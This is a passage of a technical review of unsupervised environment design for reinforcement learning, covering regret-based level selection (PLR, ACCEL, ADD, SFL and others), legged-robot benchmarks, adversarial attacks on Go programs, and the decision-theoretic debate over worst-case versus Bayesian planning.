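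Jiang and colleagues analysed this as a game with two designers. One offers the levels with the highest regret and provides a share q of the agent's training. The other picks levels at random. If all returns lie between B₋ and B₊, then at a Nash equilibrium the agent's largest regret exceeds the lowest achievable by at most

2(B₊ − B₋)(1 − q)

With returns between 0 and 1 and an even split between the designers, this bound is 1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. The gap exists because the agent may give up some performance on the hardest levels to do better on typical ones.

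When q is 1, the gap disappears. Robust PLR therefore updates the policy only on replayed levels. The agent still plays new random levels, but only so that the algorithm can score them. Robust PLR discards much of the agent's experience this way, yet it did better than the original PLR on unfamiliar mazes and racetracks.

The guarantee assumes that the game reaches an equilibrium, and that the first designer knows the true regret and can offer whichever level maximises it. In practice, the algorithm uses a substitute score and can replay only levels it has already drawn.

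Jiang and colleagues also replaced the random generator with PAIRED's adversary. On the racetracks, PAIRED alone often exploited differences between its two agents by producing simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. Adding replay made the tracks complex again. Both designers in this combination maximise regret, so the equilibrium policy is a minimax regret policy whatever share of the training each provides.

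### Editing and generating levels

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes small random edits to high-scoring levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited versions that also score highly. Many small edits can produce a complicated level that the random generator would almost never create. Like robust PLR, ACCEL guarantees that the agent has a minimax regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium.

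ACCEL's levels become more complex during training, but not necessarily because its score selects hard ones. Chung, Lee and colleagues observed the same growth in mazes with up to 60 blocks on a 13 × 13 grid, and pointed out that random edits tend to increase the number of blocks in these mazes anyway.

Their own method, ADD, which they describe in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024), generates levels with a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a plausible example remains. The researchers first trained it on 10 million random mazes. During the agent's training, a second network predicts the distribution of the agent's returns on any given level, and ADD estimates regret as

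the average of the highest predicted returns − the average of all predicted returns

Because this regret estimate comes from a network, ADD can calculate how a small change to the level would affect the estimate. At each noise-removal step, ADD shifts the level slightly in the direction that raises the estimated regret. However, if the agent always gets the same return on a level, the estimated regret should be zero even if a better policy exists.

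An adversary that only maximised regret might offer the same level again and again. ADD therefore adds a bonus for variety, based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the adversary spreads its choices. The adversary's best distribution then gives each level a probability proportional to

exp(ω × regret)

where a higher ω means a smaller bonus. With ω = 10, a level with a regret of 0.9 comes up 20 times as often as one with a regret of 0.6. Chung and colleagues prove that this modified game has an equilibrium when the numbers of states, actions and levels are finite. They don't prove that training reaches it, and they acknowledge that the error in estimated regret has no tight bound.

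On 12 test mazes, ADD's agents had an average success rate of 85%, compared with 72% for ACCEL and 63% for the diffusion model without guidance, which did about as well as domain randomization. ADD's lead over ACCEL depends on whether training is measured in environment steps or agent updates, because ACCEL uses many steps to score levels without updating the agent. When the researchers halved ADD's steps to give both methods the same number of updates, ADD's success rate fell to 72%, the same as ACCEL's.

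A second test used a two-legged walker on rough ground. Random terrain was so hard that agents trained by every other method consistently earned returns of zero or less on their training levels. ADD's levels became simpler during training, and its agents earned positive returns on them. These agents also had the highest average return on all six test terrains. ADD's designer helped the agent here by making the task easier, even though it is nominally an adversary that aims to maximise regret.

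### A teacher rewarded for progress

Another option is to reward the designer openly for helping. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, describe SHED, a teacher that is itself a reinforcement learning agent. Its state is a list of the trained agent's scores on a fixed set of m evaluation levels, and its action is the choice of the next training level. After the agent has trained on that level, the teacher's reward is

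(sum of the changes in the m scores) − η × (unevenness of those changes)

Unevenness here means the standard deviation of the score changes divided by their average. Suppose there are two evaluation levels and η is 0.1. If both scores rise by 0.2, the teacher's reward is 0.4. If one rises by 0.4 and the other doesn't change, the total improvement is the same, but the unevenness is 1.41 and the reward falls to 0.26.

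Every decision the teacher makes requires a full round of training for the agent, so the teacher gathers experience slowly. SHED adds synthetic experience from a diffusion model that has learned how an agent's scores change after training on a given level. Once trained, the teacher can be reused for new agents. On lunar-landing, walking and maze tasks, SHED outperformed the methods it was compared with, including ACCEL and PAIRED, with fewer interactions between teacher and agent.

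SHED has no minimax guarantee. Its theory instead addresses whether a finite set of evaluation levels can represent everything the agent can do. The proof assumes that a small change to a level causes only a small change in the agent's performance. This is reasonable when the change is to the slope of a hill, but not in a maze, where one extra wall can block the only route.

### An algorithm that converges

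The guarantees for PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL all begin with "if training reaches an equilibrium", and adversarial training often fails to. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, changed the game so that they could prove convergence. They begin with a fixed set of N levels. The adversary doesn't build levels but chooses a probability yᵢ for each one, and it gets an entropy bonus like ADD's:

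minimise over π the maximum over y of [ Σ yᵢ × Regret(π, level i) − α Σ yᵢ ln yᵢ ]

The bonus gives the adversary a single best response, which changes smoothly as the agent learns. Without it, the adversary would do best to put all its probability on the level with the highest regret, and a tiny change in the agent's policy could make it switch to a completely different level.

Their algorithm, NCC (short for nonconvex-concave), repeats three steps:

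1. Score the agent on all N levels.
2. Update the agent by a small step, using levels drawn from y.
3. Update y by a larger step towards the levels with higher scores.

The difference in step size lets the adversary stay close to its best response while the agent changes slowly. Zhang, Hu and Başar used a double loop for the same purpose in linear systems.

The theorem guarantees that at least one of the policies found during training is nearly stationary, meaning that no small change to the network's parameters would noticeably lower the maximum in the formula. This is weaker than guaranteeing a minimax regret policy, because there may be a much better policy that small changes can't reach. The nearly stationary policy also may not be the last one found. In terms of the earlier proof of robustness, the adversary has a true best response but the agent has only a local one. The theorem also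 assumes bounded rewards, a smooth network, and a minimum probability for every action and every level. At high precision, halving the permitted error takes up to 16 times as many steps.

The variety bonus weakens the guarantee on regret. Because entropy is at most ln N, even a policy that solved the modified game perfectly could have a largest regret up to α ln N above the lowest possible (ignoring the minimum probability for each level). In the maze experiments with true regret, N was 4,000 and α was 0.032, so the gap could be as large as 0.27 in a task where the highest return is at most 1. The guarantee also covers only the N levels in the set.

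In practice, Monette and colleagues dropped several of the theorem's conditions because this improved performance. The practical version uses PPO, a standard learning algorithm. It can score levels by any measure, including learnability, and can replace low-scoring levels with new ones. When learnability is the score, the game is no longer zero-sum and the convergence proof doesn't apply.

They tested this version on three benchmarks. In Minigrid, a set of simple grid mazes, they could calculate the true regret, and NCC with true regret clearly beat every other method on the hardest solvable mazes. In XLand-Minigrid, where the rules as well as the layout vary, NCC improved on earlier methods only when it used learnability. They set α to 0 there, which removed the bonus that the proof needs. In Craftax, a large survival game, NCC with a version of learnability for graded returns did about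 as well as a simpler method that used the same score. The experiments support using true regret where it is available, but they don't show that the conditions for convergence explain the practical algorithm's performance.

### What the scores select

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether PVL and MaxMC identify levels with high regret. They used JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot navigates around obstacles with a laser scanner. For an agent trained with PLR, they collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved, and calculated both scores for each level. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that many levels the agent had already mastered also scored high, as the maze did in the earlier example. The researchers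 suspect that the value function predicts returns inaccurately because the robot sees too little of its surroundings.

The stores of levels had the same problem. These are averages over the whole of training.

| Method and score | Average success rate on stored levels | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
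| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Selection by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

These methods choose levels that the agent solves 97% of the time, which an adversary trying to make the agent fail would be unlikely to choose. Any success the methods have in practice therefore doesn't come from playing the minimax regret game.

The last row shows Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which Rutherford and colleagues propose as an alternative. At regular intervals, SFL tries the current policy on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability for the next period of training. The extra trials add little time because they run in parallel and don't update the policy. A training run in JaxNav took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with ordinary PLR and 84 with robust PLR.

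To compare the trained agents, the researchers drew 10,000 random solvable levels and found those where each agent did worst. They then ran each agent on its worst levels again, so that a few unlucky attempts wouldn't distort the result. Over all 10,000 levels, the methods performed about equally well. On each agent's worst levels, SFL did better than PLR, ACCEL and domain randomization in both JaxNav and Minigrid. It also did better in a version of JaxNav with four robots and in XLand-Minigrid, where ACCEL wasn't tested.

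In single-robot JaxNav, only an idealised method matched SFL. It sampled only solvable levels and scored them by failure rate, which is close to true regret. The same score did poorly when the sample included unsolvable levels, because their failure rate is 100%. Regret therefore seems to be a good objective but hard to measure. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, likewise argue that existing approximations of regret miss challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow.

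In further tests, using learnability as the score in PLR and ACCEL improved both methods, while using PVL in SFL made it worse. A cruder score that rated all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 equally still beat the older methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, though by less than learnability did. Much of SFL's advantage thus comes from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves.

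SFL's designer looks for levels of middling difficulty, without opposing the agent or measuring its progress. It has no worst-case guarantee, since it ignores any level the agent has never solved. The researchers note that learnability also requires a clear success or failure and a deterministic environment. Even when these conditions are met, SFL doesn't solve regret stagnation. An agent that has to guess in a T-maze succeeds half the time however long it trains, so the T-maze keeps the maximum learnability of 0.25.

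### Easy levels for four-legged robots

Most of these comparisons used mazes, grid games and simple walkers. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, October 2026) presents a benchmark that compares 14 ways of choosing levels on five simulated four-legged robots. A level consists of eight terrain parameters, including slope, stair height and gap width. All runs use the same learning algorithm, with five runs for each combination of method and robot, or 350 in total. An attempt succeeds if the robot covers a set distance without falling.

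ACCEL often starts from very easy levels and edits them, while domain randomization usually samples the full range from the beginning. If ACCEL performs better, the reason may be the easy levels rather than how it selects among them. The benchmark therefore includes two forms of domain randomization that don't adapt to the agent. One reduces every random level to a tenth of its full difficulty, and the other gives each level a random difficulty between zero and full.

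It also includes a terrain curriculum common in legged robotics. Each level has eleven grades of difficulty. The robot moves up a grade when at least half its attempts succeed and down when it covers too little ground. The curriculum helps the agent and keeps the difficulty moderate, without estimating regret or using a store of levels.

The table shows average success rates in per cent for eight of the 14 methods. The first number in each cell is for random levels at a quarter of full difficulty. The second is for kinds of terrain absent from training, such as regular staircases, trenches and waves.

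| Method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, full range | 85 / 53 | 35 / 30 | 20 / 20 | 21 / 22 | 15 / 10 |
| Domain randomization, easy levels | 90 / 55 | 62 / 39 | 33 / 24 | 60 / 28 | 14 / 8 |
| Domain randomization, mixed difficulty | 90 / 59 | 61 / 43 | 26 / 27 | 36 / 34 | 16 / 12 |
| Terrain curriculum | 88 / 59 | 62 / 46 | 34 / 28 | 60 / 43 | 17 / 12 |
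| Robust PLR | 87 / 55 | 46 / 38 | 24 / 24 | 34 / 37 | 14 / 10 |
| Robust PLR with learnability | 86 / 56 | 45 / 41 | 22 / 25 | 31 / 45 | 17 / 15 |
| ACCEL | 91 / 58 | 54 / 45 | 28 / 33 | 55 / 38 | 17 / 17 |
| PAIRED | 82 / 50 | 29 / 37 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 27 | 18 / 15 |

Training on easy levels explains most of the gains over full-range domain randomization on random test levels. ACCEL beat full-range randomization by 19 percentage points on Go1 and 34 on Barkour, but domain randomization on easy levels beat full-range randomization by 27 and 39. The random test levels are fairly easy, which favours methods that train on easy levels, but that can't be the whole explanation. Full-range randomization was also significantly worse than the best method on all five robots when tested on full-difficulty levels, the kind it trains on. A robot that falls almost immediately on most of its training levels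 probably gets little useful experience from them.

On the unfamiliar terrain, mixed difficulty beat easy levels alone on every robot. ACCEL beat mixed difficulty by 3 to 6 points on four of the five robots and was a point behind on W01-TEK. Adapting the levels to the agent seems to help with unfamiliar terrain, but by much less than a comparison with full-range domain randomization would suggest. ACCEL also used some of its steps to score levels, so on Go1 only 786 million of its billion steps trained the robot.

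Gilewicz and colleagues counted how often each method was the best, or not significantly worse than the best, across 20 combinations of five robots and four sets of test levels. The terrain curriculum met this standard in 13 cases, ACCEL in 11, and PAIRED in one, on Spot. Full-range domain randomization and robust PLR never met it. PAIRED took almost twice as long to run because it trains a second agent. A variant in which PAIRED's two agents learn from each other had the best result on Spot's unfamiliar terrain, at 23%, but failed almost completely on Go2, at 0.2%.

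The learnability score gave less of an advantage here than in JaxNav. It raised robust PLR's success rate on unfamiliar terrain from 37% to 45% for Barkour but made little difference for Go1, Go2 or W01-TEK. One possible reason is that the value function in this benchmark receives a map of the ground ahead, so PVL may have been more accurate than in JaxNav. The benchmark also applied learnability within PLR's store instead of regularly testing thousands of new levels, as SFL does.

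Some of the differences between methods are hard to interpret. The robots' commands include turning, so even a perfect walker on flat ground would cover the required distance on only about 70% of Go1's levels and 62% of Spot's. The best methods on Go1 were already close to that limit. On Go1 and Barkour, success rates were still rising when training stopped, so the ranking might change with longer training. Some of the statistically significant differences may be due to chance, because each method had only five runs and there was no correction for the number of comparisons.

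### Levels written by a language model

All the methods so far vary a fixed list of parameters or the layout of a grid. A language model can instead write a level as a computer program, which can also change the rules. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), Mitsides, Faldor and Cully used this approach in Craftax, where an agent must gather resources, make tools and fight through dungeons. The agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning policy. The language model only designs the levels, writing programs that can place resources and enemies, give the agent starting equipment, change the combat rules and set a goal.

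The method, DiCode, creates each new level by modifying an existing one. It considers only levels that the agent solves at least half the time and whose earlier modifications, if any, were too large a step, meaning that the agent solves them less than a quarter of the time. Among these, it favours levels with high learnability. The language model receives a description of the chosen level and the agent's success rates on it and on the full game. It describes a new level in words and then writes the code. DiCode then runs each program briefly and discards those that don't work.

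Craftax gives frequent small rewards for things like eating and collecting resources, so the agent could earn a good return while ignoring the level's goal, a problem the other methods don't have. The language model would then receive a low success rate and wrongly treat the level as too hard. Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's latest average return in the full game.

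DiCode always spends 20% of its simulation budget on the full game, because the aim is to do well there. Its agents had an average return 17% higher than agents trained by the best competing method. They sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained by earlier methods never won. The language model often made levels harder by removing resources it had provided in earlier ones. Stronger language models produced better sequences of levels. DiCode's designer has no incentive to make the agent fail, and the researchers measured success by average return in a single target game, not by the worst case over a set of environments.

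## When worst-case selection is a sound model of the world

The methods that trained the four-legged robots best were hardly adversarial, and neither was DiCode. But a designer must also decide what to assume about the conditions the agent will meet after training, and can assume the worst for two quite different reasons.

A designer may assume worst-case selection for two reasons. The first is a prediction that something in the environment will look for the agent's weaknesses and use them. Evidence about motives and abilities can support or refute this prediction. The second is that treating the environment as if it were hostile produces a policy with a guarantee that holds whatever the configurator wants. This requires a sensible uncertainty set and a reason to accept the performance lost to caution, but no evidence of hostility.

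### From equilibrium to deployment

It is tempting to go straight from "this policy is an equilibrium against an adversary" to "this policy is safe to deploy". The step needs five premises:

1. The conditions at deployment belong to the uncertainty set.
2. Nothing in the real environment knows more, or can act later, than the adversary in the model.
3. The reward measures what the designer cares about in every configuration in the set.
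4. Training brought the policy close to the equilibrium.
5. The guaranteed return is high enough, and worth what the agent gives up elsewhere to get it.

If premises 1 to 4 hold, the agent's average return is at least roughly the value of the game. Premise 5 is a judgement about whether that return is good enough.

No designer can list everything that might happen, so premise 1 is never certain. In the trials with two-armed robots, for instance, no setting of the simulator's parameters would have made the cardboard bend. Suppose the real conditions fall outside the set with probability δ, and the agent's return there could be as low as L. If v is the guaranteed return inside the set, the designer can promise an overall average of only

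(1 − δ)v + δL

With v = 2, δ = 0.05 and L = −100, this is −3.1, so a 5% chance of being wrong about the set outweighs the guarantee. The designer can respond by widening the set or, as in H-infinity control, by adding a disturbance that represents whatever the model leaves out. The agent can also check whether the transitions it sees are plausible under the set, and stop if they aren't. This check would help with a payload slightly too heavy, but not if the first mistake is fatal.

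Premise 2 matters a great deal for policies that randomise. In the gait game, a robot that uses the stiff gait one time in three guarantees an average of 2, provided the conditions don't depend on which gait it has drawn. An opponent that saw the gait first would answer the stiff gait with oil and the soft gait with a heavy load. The average would then fall to 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1, or about 0.67, less than the 1 that the soft gait guarantees on its own.

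It is safer to model an adversary that sees at least as much as any real one and moves at least as late, because the guarantee then also holds against the real one. However, the agent may prepare for attacks that no real adversary could carry out. For example, a rectangular uncertainty set lets a friction coefficient differ from room to room even when the real coefficient is the same in every room.

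### A reward that holds in rare situations

An adversary searches for unusual configurations, which are where the designer is least likely to have checked the reward. Suppose a mouse in a maze earns 1 when a sensor registers cheese, and in a few mazes a yellow sticker also sets off the sensor. A mouse that ignores the sticker has high regret under this reward. A regret-maximising adversary will therefore keep generating sticker mazes until the mouse learns to chase stickers, which makes the policy robust with respect to the wrong reward.

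An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, and worst-case training can help with this problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue a goal the designer didn't intend. In one of their tasks, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the top-left corner of nearly all the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner therefore does well in training, and only the few mazes with the cheese elsewhere, here called telltale mazes, reveal that it learned the wrong goal.

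Let α be the share of telltale mazes in training, and let returns lie between 0 and 1. Going to the corner in every maze then lowers the average training return by at most α. If training stops within ε of the best average and α is no larger than ε, it may produce a corner-seeking mouse. With α = 0.01, for example, such a mouse can score within 0.01 of the best average in training and earn almost nothing once the cheese moves.

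Minimax regret rules this out. The mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy can be optimal in every maze, and the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε in each maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes it meets later. The designer doesn't have to anticipate which wrong goal the mouse might learn. As before, an approximate equilibrium gives an approximate guarantee. When the agent can't see everything about the level, the unavoidable regret that Beukman and colleagues describe weakens the bound.

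The researchers compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL, varying α from 0.001% to 10%. Domain randomization produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the training mazes were telltale, while every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1%. In a second task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the mouse could learn to go to the dish instead. Here domain randomization needed about 1% of the mazes to be telltale, and even 1.5 billion steps of it did less to prevent the wrong goal than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

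The clearest failure came in a third task, where the mouse opens chests for reward and uses up a key on each one. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that kept collecting keys wasted time. ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated regret from the mouse's highest return so far, much as MaxMC does. The mouse rarely got a high return by luck in mazes with few chests, so the estimate was too low in the very mazes that would have exposed the problem. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact regret, it was robust in all three tasks at every α above zero.

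The adversary must also be able to produce the telltale mazes. With α = 0, ACCEL succeeded only if its random edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. Adversaries that minimised return instead of regret failed completely. In the cheese task, they filled about 80% of their store with unsolvable mazes for most values of α, and the mice they trained did badly even in ordinary mazes.

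The dish task was also designed to bias the mouse towards the dish, since its observations included the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the dish's position was included only once, domain randomization was fairly robust too. The study therefore shows that regret can correct a bias towards the wrong goal, but not how often such a bias arises elsewhere.

All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the telltale mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in these corner cases, and they suggest methods that treat the goal as uncertain there. Inspecting the levels an adversary chooses is also a reasonable way for a designer to find sticker mazes before the mouse finds them.

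### An attacker who studies the policy

Premise 4 is hard to check because even a freshly trained adversary may miss a weakness. This matters a lot for an agent that faces a real attacker, who can copy the finished policy and train against it for as long as they like.

Early evidence came from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), in which researchers attacked simulated humanoids that had learned sports by playing against each other. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The blocker that the researchers trained made the runner fall over by lying on the ground in odd positions, without ever learning to tackle. The runner did better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it, so the problem was how it reacted to what it saw. Perhaps a stronger player would have coped, since these humanoids weren't very good at their games.

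Go is a much better test, because programs play it far better than people do and nearly all the other premises hold. The rules fix every legal move, both players see the whole board, and only winning counts. A finite game of this kind has an equilibrium, and a program that played it would score at least 50% over games with alternating colours, whatever its opponent did. A program that loses much more than half of such games must therefore be far from equilibrium.

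*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers that won over 97% of games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, when it was playing at superhuman strength. Training the attackers took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and they lose to amateurs. In their best-known attack, which human experts can copy, they let KataGo surround some of their stones with a large ring, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until they capture it.

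This could have been an isolated bug, so *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix it. KataGo's developers had already added hand-made positions from the ring attack to its training, and the researchers tested the resulting networks. They also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained in turn, much as in RARL. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the type of network was at fault.

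The hand-made positions and the nine rounds both protected well against the original attack. The table shows the results against attackers trained after the defences were in place. "Search" measures how much the defended program looks ahead before each move, and about 64 is enough for KataGo to be superhuman.

| Defence | New attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Tempts the program to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
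| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People see only slight differences between them, and a novice can learn to defend against them all, but the programs didn't generalise from one to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays an equally strong opponent with the same reasoning may never explore such positions.

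The defences helped. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% as much computing power as the defender, but it won only 4% of games when the defender searched eight times as much. Blocking any one known attack also took relatively little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them, so faster ways to find attacks might eventually yield a robust program. When nobody can prove that a policy is near equilibrium, the least computing power needed for any known attack is probably the most useful number a designer can report.

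KataGo has gained stronger transformer networks since these tests, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis. The transformer in the 2024 tests lost to ring attacks, so the new design alone may not have removed the weakness. In August 2026, the eight-time world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing messy, deliberately stupid moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). No game records support the remark, so it is weak evidence.

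Beating KataGo by honest play is still hard. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he beat it two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Average strength is clearly different from worst-case strength.

The pattern also appears outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns neural networks that diagnose errors in a quantum computer. A learned attacker fooled one of these networks in 91.2% of attempts. After adversarial training, the same attacker succeeded in only 16.2%, and ordinary accuracy fell from about 96% to 94.5%. The researchers then trained a new attacker, which found a weak point the old one had not used.

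*Position* (2025), a paper on what robustness guarantees mean for security, describes a similar cycle across machine learning, in which each defence targets a specific attack and the next attack bypasses it. Outside Go, premise 1 can also fail, because an attacker isn't limited to the kinds of interference the designer anticipated.

### Wind, shops and teachers

The worst case in H-infinity control can be realistic even though most environments aren't hostile. Wind isn't chosen to exploit a drone's controller, so the hostile opponent is false as a prediction. But for the controllers u = −0.618x and u = −0.758x, the disturbance that does the most damage for its energy is a long, steady push, and steady wind is common.

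Other worst cases depend on the environment staying synchronized with the agent. In the earlier example with two rooms, the agent earned nothing because λ alternated between 0 and 1, moving the agent to the other room every time. If λ were instead 0 or 1 at random, the chance of this happening 50 times in a row would be 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵.

The number of flights matters too. An owner who flies 100 times has about a 1% chance of meeting a gust pattern that occurs once in 10,000 flights, while a company that makes 100,000 flights should expect to meet it ten times. Worst-case planning for wind is therefore valid but cautious, as long as the set of conditions it considers includes the weather the aircraft will meet. How much caution makes sense depends on frequencies that the designer can measure.

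A shop owner does respond to customers, but out of self-interest. Ramponi and colleagues suggest that an owner who knows which products are popular could place other products nearby. The owner has no reason to hide the milk where nobody could find it, even though that would hurt customers more.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A customer can order online, which is worth 4, or visit a shop without knowing its layout.

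| Layout | Customer's return from a visit | Owner's profit from a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route to everything | 8 | 2 |
| Detour past tempting products | 6 | 5 |
| Maze | 1 | 0, because customers give up |

The owner chooses the detour. A customer who expects this visits the shop and gets 6, while one who plans for the worst layout orders online and gets 4. The guarantee of 4 is valid, but both the customer and the owner do worse than if the customer had visited. When the owner's interests are known, a better model has separate rewards for the owner and the customer, as in the non-cooperative configurable process. Worst-case planning makes more sense when those interests are unknown, or when a bad visit would be disastrous.

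A student who assumes that a helpful teacher is hostile loses useful information. Suppose a question has four possible answers and the teacher's hints are right 90% of the time. A student who follows the hints scores 90%. A student who thinks the teacher may be hostile can guarantee only 25%, by guessing at random, because following the hints more often than chance would give a hostile teacher a reason to mislead.

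### Whether planning should ignore likelihood

Nobody is trying to make the agent fail in any of these three cases, which raises the main objection to premise 5. A Bayesian assigns a probability to each possible configuration and chooses the policy with the highest average return. On this view, worst-case planning ignores what the designer knows about how likely each configuration is. The economist John Harsanyi illustrated this in 1975 with a choice between a dull, badly paid job at home and a much better one in a distant city. The better job requires a flight, and the plane might crash, so maximin recommends the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

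A worst-case policy is also the best response to the least favourable distribution, so its user acts as if that distribution were true. In the gait game, that distribution gives the heavy load a probability of 1/2. If the stiff gait's return under the heavy load rises from 4 to 10, this probability falls to 1/4, although nothing about loads or floors has changed. Bayesians can further object that beliefs about the world shouldn't depend on the robot's returns.

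The usual defence of worst-case selection starts from doubt that designers have the probabilities a Bayesian needs. Daniel Ellsberg (1961) imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

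Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, showed that such choices can be perfectly orderly. They replaced the single probability distribution with a set C of distributions and valued each option at

the minimum over q in C of the average utility under q

If C allows any proportion of black and yellow, red has a 1/3 chance of winning, while black's chance could be as low as 0. "Black or yellow" has a 2/3 chance, while the chance for "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3. Both popular choices make sense if people judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning. The theorem derives the formula from conditions on preferences. One condition is that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either, because it hedges, as the robot does when it mixes its gaits.

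Because the set C contains beliefs, it can be narrow, which answers Harsanyi's example. Someone who thinks the chance of a crash is between one in a million and one in ten million can still take the flight. The theorem doesn't say how to choose C, though. Bayesians also object that a person who updates every belief in the set as evidence comes in may want to abandon a plan that looked best at the start. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that this doesn't happen if the set of beliefs is rectangular, in much the same sense that an uncertainty set can be.

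The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent took a different route, which they borrowed from robust control. They start from a best-guess model p̂ and let an imaginary adversary replace it with any other distribution p, at a price:

minimum over p of { average utility under p + θ × KL(p, p̂) }

The adversary's penalty grows with the KL divergence between its chosen model and the best guess, so its choice still depends on likelihood. H-infinity control uses the same idea but penalizes energy instead of KL divergence. Kim and Sreenath's method replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on KL divergence.

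The running robot has a 0.2 chance of falling, and staying upright is worth 2 more than falling. The adversary raises the chance of falling to 0.23 at θ = 10, 0.40 at θ = 2, and 0.93 at θ = 0.5.

Hansen and Sargent also have a sensible way to choose θ, which is to ask whether a statistician could use the available data to distinguish the adversary's model from the best guess. Suppose the statistician must decide whether the chance of falling is 0.2 or 0.4. After ten recorded steps, the better-fitting model is the wrong one about 24% of the time, so a designer with so little data has good reason to worry about 0.4. After 100 steps the error rate is about 1%, and θ = 2 looks too pessimistic.

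In distributionally robust planning, the designer specifies a set of beliefs, each a probability distribution over whole configurations, and maximises the lowest average return across that set. This becomes ordinary averaging if the set contains a single distribution, and worst-case planning if it contains every possible distribution.

In the original gait game, suppose the designer thinks the probability of a heavy load is between 0.6 and 0.9. The stiff gait then averages at least 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, which is more than the worst-case mixture's 2, so the robot should use it. If the range is 0.3 to 0.9 instead, it includes the least favourable value of 1/2, and no policy can guarantee an average above the 2 that the mixture already guarantees. Relying on such a range can also reduce protection, since a robot that always uses the stiff gait earns nothing whenever the floor is oily.

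Against wind, the Bayesian has the better of the argument, because weather records exist and the weather doesn't depend on the controller. A designer with plenty of data should use it, and can add caution in proportion to the doubt that remains. The objection has much less force against an attacker who studies the policy. The probability of each configuration then depends on which policy the designer picks. A Bayesian who is sure that the attacker will find the worst configuration for any policy should expect π to earn exactly

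the minimum over P in the set of R(π, P)

and will choose the robust policy too. The two sides disagree only when the environment doesn't adapt to the agent, or when nobody knows whether it does.

### Conditions for using the model

The table assumes that the other premises hold in each row.

| Condition | Worst-case selection is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent can find and choose the worst configuration in the set | Exact | A strong attacker in Go |
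| Nobody is hostile, but the worst configuration is also a common one | Nearly exact | Steady wind on the drone |
| The environment is indifferent, and the worst configuration is rare | Cautious but valid | Rare gust patterns |
| The configurator has its own interests, which only partly conflict with the agent's | Cautious but valid as a guarantee, misleading as a prediction | The shop layout |
| The model lets the adversary see or change more than anything real can | Cautious but valid | One friction coefficient that the model varies by room |
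| The configurator is helpful, and its choices carry information | Misleading as a prediction, with a valid but very low guarantee | The teacher's hints |
| Conditions that matter lie outside the set | Misleading | Cardboard that bends |
| A real opponent sees more or moves later than the model allows | Misleading | An opponent that sees which gait the robot has drawn |
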